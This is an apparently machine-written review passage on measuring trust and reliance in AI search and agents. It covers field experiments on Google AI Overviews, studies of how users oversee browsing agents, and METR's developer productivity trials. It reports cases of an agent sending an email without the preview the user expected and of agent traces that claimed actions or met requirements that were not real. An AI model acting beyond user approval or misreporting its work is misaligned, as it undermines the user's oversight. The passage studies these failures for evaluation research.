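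Other designers have tried to make people think harder about what they read. Singh and colleagues tested their reflection prompts in an experiment with 146 people, who each researched either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during school exams. Those who received the prompts were more confident in their eventual opinions (p = 0.035).

The effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. On the music question, people with prompts asked a wider range of questions (p = 0.045), but the difference on social media could have been chance. Prompts did not significantly increase the number of sources opened, the number of queries sent or the time spent searching on either topic. On average, people opened 2.76 sources with prompts and 2.61 without on social media, and 2.78 with and 2.49 without on music. With this many comparisons, one p-value just under 0.05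 is weak evidence.

The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because neither question has a correct answer and the researchers have not yet analysed their test of what people learned. Singh and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect deeper engagement with the sources. But people did not open significantly more sources, so the prompts may instead have made them feel they had been thorough.

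In a preregistered trial by Bink and colleagues, 261 people searched for whether a medical treatment, such as traction for back pain, works. Each question had a known answer. One group had ordinary search results, while another also had an AI overview designed to give the wrong answer to anyone who asked the question directly. The third group had the same misleading overview and a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources but did not answer the medical question.

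People engaged with the coaching and reflected on their own reasoning, but they did not answer significantly more questions correctly or search significantly more. The researchers think talking to the coach left less time for looking at the evidence. Some participants also wanted a quick answer, which the coach was designed to withhold. A single session may be too short to learn a new habit, but the result is a reason not to treat a good conversation as evidence that it helped.

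### What ratings and behaviour can each support

Questionnaires usually measure trust in a tool in general, while reliance concerns one answer at a time. Someone with a low opinion of chatbots can still copy an answer because checking would take ten minutes and little depends on the result, and someone who trusts a chatbot can still check every answer it gives about a medicine. So measures of trust and reliance can differ even if everyone answers the questionnaire honestly.

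Li and Aral report that trust predicts behaviour, because people who gave higher trust ratings spent less time on a page. The relationship is statistically significant but tiny. Each extra point of trust went with about 1.1 seconds less on a page, and trust accounted for only around 0.1% of the variation in time. A team could not use these ratings to predict which users would read carefully, and time on a page is not the same as reliance.

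Satisfaction can also reflect real benefits other than correctness. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. People performed no differently with the two tools, but with Bing Chat they needed less effort, were more satisfied and felt more successful. Their satisfaction was reasonable, because a tool that gives the same results for less work is better, but their feeling of greater success was mistaken.

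Ratings and votes are therefore suitable for judging tone, layout, relevance and whether people will want to use a product again. They can also help choose between tools whose accuracy an evaluator has checked separately. They are a poor basis for deciding how to display citations, whether to keep a warning or whether a tool is safe for medical questions. For those decisions, the evaluator needs to measure reliance.

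Behavioural measures also have limits. A warning that makes people check every answer may eliminate overreliance in a paid study but drive users away from the product, and researchers would have to ask users why they left. Searching had different results in the two error experiments, which suggests that behavioural measures also depend on the incentives and sources the researcher provides.

A questionnaire is much more informative if people rate individual answers and the researcher knows which are wrong. Nahar and colleagues compared ratings of right and wrong answers, so they could see that search results improved people's judgement. An average over all nine answers would have shown only that people with search results gave lower ratings.

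## Do laboratory findings hold in everyday search?

In most of the experiments on trust, participants looked for answers to a researcher's questions in a single session, knowing that someone would examine the results. In everyday search, a person who wants to know how long cooked chicken keeps has a reason to care about the answer, already knows something about the chicken, and can stop searching at any time.

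Because of these differences, laboratory participants may check a source because they feel watched, or not check it because nothing depends on the answer. A single session also can't show how people use a tool once it is familiar. Some researchers therefore favor field experiments, in which they change the product during people's own searches. Search companies can do this with millions of users, but outside researchers need their own way to change the company's pages.

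### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension to study everyday search. They recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific and observed each of them for two weeks in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned 396 people to a control group with ordinary Google search, 374 to a version without AI Overviews, and 295 to a version that sent every query to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

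In the group without overviews, the extension removed any that Google sent and moved the other results up to fill the space. It also recorded that Google had sent one and where on the page it would have appeared, so the researchers knew which searches triggered an overview in both groups (43% in the control group and 41% in the other).

This record let the researchers compare searches that triggered an overview in one group with searches that triggered one in the other. Without it, the comparison would not have been fair, because Google adds overviews to some kinds of search more than others, and people who type the name of a website will usually click regardless of what else is on the page. The remaining searches were a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. Clicks on them did not differ significantly between the groups.

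Participants knew that the extension recorded their browsing, which may have affected what they searched for. But this applied equally to both groups, and over 95% of people in each said they had noticed no change to Google or were not sure. Sen remarked that only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*).

### The effect on clicks

Agarwal and Sen released a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. The revision covers 68,089 searches, down from 70,132, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The table covers only searches that triggered an overview, and counts clicks on unpaid links to other websites.

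| | Overview hidden | Overview shown | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, April draft | 0.61 | 0.38 | 38% fall |
| Clicks per search, June revision | 0.62 | 0.37 | 39.8% fall |
| Searches without a click, April draft | 54% | 72% | 33% rise |
| Searches without a click, June revision | 54% | 73% | 34.5% rise |

Both figures for clicks per search are percentage falls from the number of clicks without overviews. The same gap is a larger percentage of the number with overviews. If a website gets 100 visits without overviews and 60 with them, showing overviews causes a 40% fall, but hiding them causes a 67% rise (40 ÷ 60). The researchers also report that when the overview was at the top of the page, hiding it raised clicks per search by 88%, from 0.32 to 0.60. This is equivalent to a 47% fall from showing it.

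The effect across all searches was smaller because most didn't trigger an overview. The control group clicked 0.52 times per search, compared with 0.64 for the group without overviews, so overviews reduced clicks per search by about 19%.

Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no measurable effect. But Google chose the positions and may put overviews lower for different kinds of question, so moving an overview down might not restore the clicks. Clicks on advertisements did not change either, though the researchers note that these estimates are less precise.

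People rarely opened the sources that an overview cited. Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of clicks went to citations. At 0.37 clicks per search, that is roughly one citation click for every 34 overviews. People in Li and Aral's experiment made at most about one click for every three answers, so people probably check sources even less at home. The laboratory setting is therefore unlikely to explain the finding that people overlook bad links.

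### Did people miss the overviews?

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated Google Search from 1 to 5 on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The ratings were almost identical with and without overviews, at around 4. In the car study, people rated written answers much higher than links. This may be partly because they had either written answers or links, while both groups of Google users had links. Most of the Google users' searches also triggered no overview, so rating Google as a whole would dilute any benefit from overviews.

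Radsch concludes that users gain nothing measurable from overviews. That is accurate for these ratings, but people may save a few seconds per search and forget it by the end of the two weeks. Agarwal himself raises this possibility in Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. He also points out that ratings on the same questions dropped sharply in the AI Mode group, so the questions can detect at least a large change in experience.

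People whose extension forced AI Mode on every search reported average satisfaction of about 2.9 and clicked 0.36 times per search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so satisfaction across the whole group may be lower than 2.9. The ratings are also a poor guide to how people feel about AI Mode when they choose it, because the extension imposed it even when they only wanted to reach a particular website.

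A second field experiment found similar results. Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 1,100 people, summarised in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026). Removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen found a similar increase, from 40% to 50%, in the share of all searches with at least one click. AI Mode again reduced clicks and satisfaction, and it increased the use of rival search engines by 11.2 points.

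### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Google argues that overviews mostly remove clicks of little value. Its head of Search, Liz Reid, said that AI mainly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, grabs a fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). In an earlier post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) defined a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly click back.

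The field experiment can test this, because hiding the overviews restores the lost clicks. Suppose 100 searches produce 37 clicks with overviews, and 10 of these (27%) are bounces. Without overviews, the same searches would produce 62 clicks. If all 25 extra clicks were bounces, the bounce share would rise to 35 out of 62, or 56%.

Agarwal and Sen found no such rise in their revised analysis. The two groups were about equally likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about the same amount of time on the pages they opened. This is good evidence against Reid's explanation, at least for these users. But the researchers could not observe purchases, and Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else or studying types of users that the study's sample was too small to examine.

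### Pew's browsing data and Google's objection

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence came from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew analysed 68,879 Google searches made by 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

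In a statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and that it had not observed significant drops in aggregate traffic to websites. But total traffic can't show whether AI overviews reduce clicks, because an increase in searches for other reasons could offset the loss.

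The article also quotes a former Bing employee who considers the sample too small because Google handles hundreds of billions of searches a month. This objection is weak, since the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size and hardly on the size of the population. A more serious problem is that Pew didn't know what its panellists had seen. It reran their March searches in April, and Google might have added or dropped a summary by then. If such errors were unrelated to clicking, they would tend to make the two groups of searches look more alike, so they probably did not create the gap. They may help explain why Pew recorded so few clicks, because it counted a click only if the next page matched a link in the April results.

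The main weakness of Pew's comparison is that the searches themselves differed. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Pew's researchers later adjusted for query length and form and for differences between people, and the gap remained significant. But Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) say in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that their data cannot support causal claims, because searches may differ in unmeasured ways.

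Randomisation removes this problem, and the April draft also makes it possible to estimate how serious it was. The table shows the share of searches with at least one click on an outside website.

| | Control group | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an overview | 28% | 46% |
| Other searches | 50% | 53% |

Pew could only compare searches that showed an overview with searches that didn't. In the control group's column, the same comparison shows that searches with an overview were 44% less likely to lead to a click (28% against 50%). The experiment instead compares the two figures in the top row, which gives a fall of 39%. The simpler method slightly exaggerated the effect among these participants because searches that trigger overviews lead to somewhat fewer clicks even when no overview is shown. Pew's own figures give a fall of 47%. Google was right that Pew's comparison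 was imperfect, but the experiments support Pew's main finding.

### Do AI answers make people search more?

Google also says that AI features lead people to ask more questions, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group, which had overviews, averaged 98 searches, about 5 more than the group without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer searches with overviews to 22 more, so a useful increase remains possible.

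In a much larger experiment at *The Washington Post*, AI answers did increase both searching and article reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers to search its archive with or without an AI answer above the results. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often. Their article reading per search fell by 18%, but the extra searches raised their total article reading by 6%.

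The two results are compatible. The newspaper's readers were already on its website and could find only its own articles, so more searching gave them more chances to read one. A Google user, by contrast, may search again without ever leaving Google.

Field results can also depend heavily on what researchers count. Lee and colleagues report an 82% rise in total information consumption, but they count every AI answer on the page, whether or not the reader looked at it. The 6% rise in article reading is a safer estimate of how much behaviour changed. The researchers did not test what readers understood or whether the answers were accurate.

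### What browsing records leave out

Clicks alone cannot identify what information retrieval researchers call "good abandonment", a search that ends without a click because the user has found what they needed. If an overview told someone that cooked chicken keeps for a week in the fridge, and the person then closed the browser, the browser extension would record a search without a click. It would record the same thing if the overview had given the correct, shorter time.

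A field experiment can also leave out certain people. Of the 3,710 people who began Agarwal and Sen's screening survey, 1,574 did not meet the entry requirements, such as using only Chrome. Another 447 did not finish the survey or install the extension, and 581 had too little recent browsing history. People who refuse to let researchers record their browsing may be more private or careful than those who agree. The study also covered only desktop computers, so it does not show what happens on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen.

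The main experiment lasted two weeks, which is longer than a laboratory session but a short time for habits to change. Afterwards, about 60% of participants kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the two main groups' conditions. Clicks again rose when overviews disappeared, which suggests that people adjust quickly. Sen thinks the effect could shrink over months as people learn to scroll past overviews, or grow if Google makes search more like AI Mode. The overviews may also change in that time.

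### Combining everyday use with known answers

Nahar and colleagues showed in the laboratory that searching helped people notice errors, but they couldn't measure how often people would choose to search. Agarwal and Sen used browsing records to measure how often people clicked, though the records don't show whether the clicks corrected any mistakes.

Yazan and colleagues came closer to combining the two by letting participants check answers to set questions in their own browsers. Even this much freedom caused difficulties. In a pilot, the button for checking answers opened DuckDuckGo Lite, which shows no AI summaries, but participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers then linked the button to a version of Google's results without summaries, and had to watch for changes to Google's layout throughout the experiment. Newer tools make such studies easier. *SearchLog* (2026) describes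 an extension that records the search results and AI summaries participants see in a familiar browser, though its designers built it for laboratory sessions.

Researchers could also include a question with a known answer in a field experiment. They could hide overviews for a random half of participants, as Agarwal and Sen did, and pay each person a small amount to look up one fact at some point in the two weeks. With about 385 people per group, they could reliably detect a difference of around 10 percentage points in correct answers if success rates were near 50%. The researchers would still choose the question, but people would answer it at home, with the version of Google they had been using for days.

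Testing people's own questions is harder. Experts could grade the overviews the extension saved, and researchers could ask participants what they concluded. But this would mean reading private searches, and the follow-up questions might make people more careful in later searches. Planting errors gives laboratory studies much of their control, but it would be unethical in real searches because someone might act on a false answer about a medicine or a gas leak. Researchers would have to wait for the search engine to make its own mistakes, and if serious ones were rare, they would need a very large sample.

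## Can the method cope with agents that act for the user?

Someone who reads a wrong answer can still decide not to act on it, but an agent may have sent an email before its user sees the mistake. Instead of reading answers, users of an agent approve plans, watch or ignore the agent while it works, and check what it did.

Agents that act for the user make experiments harder. An agent may respond differently to the same request, and a run can take an hour. If the agent changes files or fills a shopping basket, the researcher has to restore everything before the next participant starts. Some users run several agents at once, so it is unclear how long any one task took them.

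Agent benchmarks often avoid these problems by simulating the user. Researchers who want real users can let each participant run the agent live, or record a few runs and have everyone check the same ones. Recorded runs make participants' results comparable, but nobody can step in while the agent is working.

### What to measure instead of queries

The number of queries gives a rough idea of how much work a search took. Agents need other measures, and each can mislead.

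| Measure | What the researcher records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | How often the user stops, corrects or takes over from the agent | A low number may mean that the agent did well or that nobody was watching |
| Errors caught | The share of the agent's errors that the user notices | The researcher must know about every error |
| Supervision time | Minutes spent instructing, watching, checking and repairing | Users often do other work while the agent runs |
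| Delegation | Which tasks users hand over, and which actions they want to approve | People may hand over a task because it is boring, not because they trust the agent |

Supervision time determines whether an agent saves any work:

attention saved = time to do the task by hand − (time instructing + time watching and checking + time repairing)

Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand. With an agent, the user spends 3 minutes on instructions, does something else for 30 minutes, checks the result for 8 minutes and repairs it for 4. The agent saves 5 minutes of the user's attention, but the task takes 25 minutes longer to finish. A study should report both figures, because which one matters more to users depends on whether they have other work to do or are in a hurry.

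It also matters when the user catches an error. A wrong date takes a few seconds to fix before the agent pays for a flight, but afterwards the user may lose the price of the ticket.

### Checking what an agent did

Many agents display a trace, which is a record of their plan, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can use one. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

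In the first study, participants ran the agent live on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the trace showed three items added to a food order, but the basket held only two, and the participant believed the trace.

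The aquarium task also shows how hard it is to write an answer key for an agent. Ticket prices differed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. Under a benchmark with one correct answer, at least two of these calculations would have been wrong.

The other two studies used recorded runs. In one, participants judged finished tasks using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain the differences. But participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows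 little except the process.

The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the trace. Twelve new participants judged four results with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half the results were wrong.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when catching an error | 271 | 230 |
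| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published averages. People missed the same number of errors with the new interface as with the old one. Their accuracy rose slightly because they rejected fewer correct results.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster with the new interface but were more confident when they missed one. The evidence for both is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the time difference is −1.54 to 0.12 standard deviations, which includes zero. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and its calculation assumes that several judgements by one person are independent. Still, the extra confidence is plausible, because the researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported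 as met got a green tick.

Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make this much effort in everyday life, so they would probably miss more errors there.

### Correcting the plan first

Users might avoid these errors by correcting the agent's plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement with agents as everyday assistants. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it found that involvement in planning does not support appropriate trust. Pochampally, An and Chen add in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) that people easily misjudged agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors. A plausible plan may therefore mislead people much as a plausible trace does.

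*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied planning for a team of four agents specialising in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Each plan appeared as a diagram of steps, with each step assigned to one agent. Thirteen people from an industry research laboratory received plans that could contain errors and had to repair the plans to answer questions such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average.

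Each participant used two versions of the system, with four questions on each. In the basic version, they could edit steps by hand or write feedback that made a language model redo the whole plan. The advanced version also let them redo only a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps automatically. About half started with each version.

| Average | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
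| Plan quality (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Individual operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The researchers expected better plans from the advanced version but got slightly worse ones. People needed slightly fewer rounds and found editing less tiring, but they performed about 50% more operations. If the researchers had reported only one of these measures, they could have concluded that the advanced version either reduced or increased the work of supervision.

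He and colleagues also report that participants' trust rose while their checking declined. The evidence for rising trust is poor because it compares answers to two different questions. Participants rated their trust in information from language models at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand, and their trust in the automatic merging and splitting at 5.5 afterwards. The researchers observed that participants often checked intermediate results early on but later accepted results that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so participants were probably tired, which is another reason to vary where errors appear in a study.

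### Deciding what to delegate

Some people may not want an agent to act for them at all, however good its work is. Pochampally and colleagues studied this with 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with mock documents and a test email account, so mistakes could do no harm. They did five tasks in about 45 minutes and rated each from 1 to 5.

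| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what was confusing or risky. One of them had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, meaning that users think the work is competent but regret that the agent acted without their approval. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. A benchmark that checks only the final state would count both tasks as complete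 and would not record these reactions.

The study had no rating question about regret, so the researchers inferred it from written comments and from the students' wish for the agent to ask first. Students also gave the email the lowest rating for success, so some may have disliked the email itself.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They base this on the assignment check, which had higher stakes but caused no such reaction. However, in that task the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing, so students had no irreversible action to object to. Every student also did the tasks in the same order. The researchers acknowledge both problems. A better test would keep the email task the same and randomly vary whether the agent shows a preview and whether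 the user can recall the message.

### What a dozen participants can show

Small studies are good at finding common problems. If a fault affects one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 participants will run into it, but if it affects one in 100, the chance is only 11%. This is a serious limitation when testing agents, because a rare fault may also be a severe one, such as deleting a folder.

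A small sample can also establish a very large effect. When all 20 students raise the same concern, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar students who would raise it runs from 83% to 100%. This supports adding a preview to that version of OpenClaw, though it does not show how office workers or retired people would react.

Comparing two good interfaces is much harder. Even if everyone uses both, a study of 12 or 13 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The 8-point gap in correct answers between the two planning systems is a difference of four answers, with 52 answers per system. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 26-point advantage for the basic system to a 10-point advantage for the advanced one. So neither interface study can show which design leads to more correct results, or that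 the designs are equally good.

### METR's first experiment

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran the largest experiments described here on AI in everyday work. It recruited developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The developers recorded how long each task took.

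This is more realistic than a laboratory task, and it is also a within-subjects design, because each developer worked both with and without AI.

The first experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, which only narrowly excludes zero. The result describes early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain what went wrong in the next experiment.

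Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to make them faster and were surprised by the result. Even afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by roughly 20%, when it had added 19%. This gap of about 40 percentage points is a strong argument against replacing the experiment with a questionnaire.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment. The table shows how much AI changed the time per task, with negative numbers meaning that AI saved time.

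| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero. The 10 returning developers were the ones still willing to do half their work without AI, so the change from +19% to −18% may not be reliable evidence of rapid progress.

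METR (2026) considers the new data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to give up AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. Because the pay fell as the tools improved, nobody can tell how much each contributed to this reluctance.

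### How withheld tasks bias the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them take 95 minutes and the other four take 40. If the developer submits all ten, the average time with AI is 73 minutes, a saving of 27%.

Now suppose the developer cannot face doing the last four by hand and submits only one of them.

| Tasks submitted | Average without AI | Average with AI | Measured saving |
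|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 minutes | 73 minutes | 27% |
| Six small savings, one large | 100 minutes | 87 minutes | 13% |
| Six small savings only | 100 minutes | 95 minutes | 5% |

Random assignment still works in all three rows, because it fairly compares AI with no AI on the submitted tasks. But the resulting estimate is wrong for the developer's work as a whole, which includes the withheld tasks. Adding more developers who withheld tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

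For tasks of equal length, the correction would be

true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

where w is the share of tasks withheld. If the measured saving were 4%, and developers had withheld a fifth of their tasks, on which AI would have saved 50%, the true saving would be about 13%. The trouble is that nobody knows w or the saving on the withheld tasks. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld anything, not the share of tasks.

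METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI. This is likely if developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, but in the first experiment they could not tell afterwards whether it had helped. AI may have made the work on some withheld tasks more pleasant but not faster.

After the random assignment, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest of these tasks, the average time recorded without AI will be too short, and AI will look less useful than it is.

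Running several agents made time hard to measure. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 on something else and 10 checking the result. If the task takes 45 minutes by hand, AI saved 25 minutes of the developer's attention. But a developer who recorded the full hour would report that AI made the task take a third longer.

Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had used AI. Comparing only how long tasks took doesn't account for any such differences.

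### Repairing the experiment

METR has proposed several ways around these problems. The simplest is a short, intensive experiment with higher pay. Developers are more likely to accept a week without AI than several months, and researchers can watch more closely for unfinished tasks. But at $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000 per developer, and a week is too short to show whether code written with AI causes trouble later.

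Another option is to randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI. But METR expects even more developers to refuse to take part, since they risk losing AI for the whole study. The estimate would also be less precise, because a few fast developers could end up in the same group. If 57 developers did 14 tasks each, and tasks by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the total of about 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 163 independent ones.

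Giving everyone the same task prevents people from choosing what to submit. But it also removes much of the original design's realism, because developers no longer work on their own code, and the result may hold only for that task. If one group has to work without AI, people can still refuse to join or give up halfway.

Researchers can avoid this last problem by giving everyone AI and comparing two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot of this approach. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

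Counting active time largely solves the problem of recording hours when only the agent is working. However, the 1.8 speed-up depends on when the comparison is made. If people with Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after five hours, their eight-hour result would be the same as their five-hour result. People with Fable 5 would then have reached that result only about 36 minutes sooner, but the eight-hour comparison would still give 1.8. Reporting the speed-up at several points would address this.

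The task also has a clear score, the program's running time, which an agent can measure after every change. A better model's advantage may be smaller in work where a person has to judge each result. Comparing two models also cannot show how either compares with working without AI. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons back to an older experiment that had a no-AI group, but the uncertainty would grow with each link, and the tasks would have to be similar throughout.

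### Evidence without random assignment

In June 2026, a US export-control order created an accidental experiment by making Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks. Yining Hua of Harvard studied developers who had to go back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. The amount of their work that projects accepted barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), which is a weak source because it is AI-generated.

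The developers did not choose when to lose the model, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who prefer different models. The result is compatible with METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the pilot's Opus 4.6, so the gap between the models may have been smaller. Projects also accept changes only after someone has reviewed them, and a faster agent does not give reviewers more time. The same article reports that starting to use a coding agent increased accepted work far more than changing models did. But developers choose when to start, and may do so when they have an unusual amount of work.

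Surveys are even cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but might never have bothered to build it without AI.

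The answers are still probably too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

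Another way to get a control group would be to take AI away from some of the survey's respondents for a month, as METR suggests. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical.

Researchers could do this by reversing the bidding that Anthis and colleagues used. Developers would name the lowest payment they would accept for a month without AI. Each would then draw a random offer, and those whose offer was high enough would take the money and work without AI. Among developers who named the same price, chance alone would decide who kept AI, so it would be fair to compare those who kept it with those who gave it up. Researchers could also check whether developers who asked for more money gained more from AI. But those who depend on AI most would probably name prices that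 no research budget could meet, so the experiment would still leave them out.
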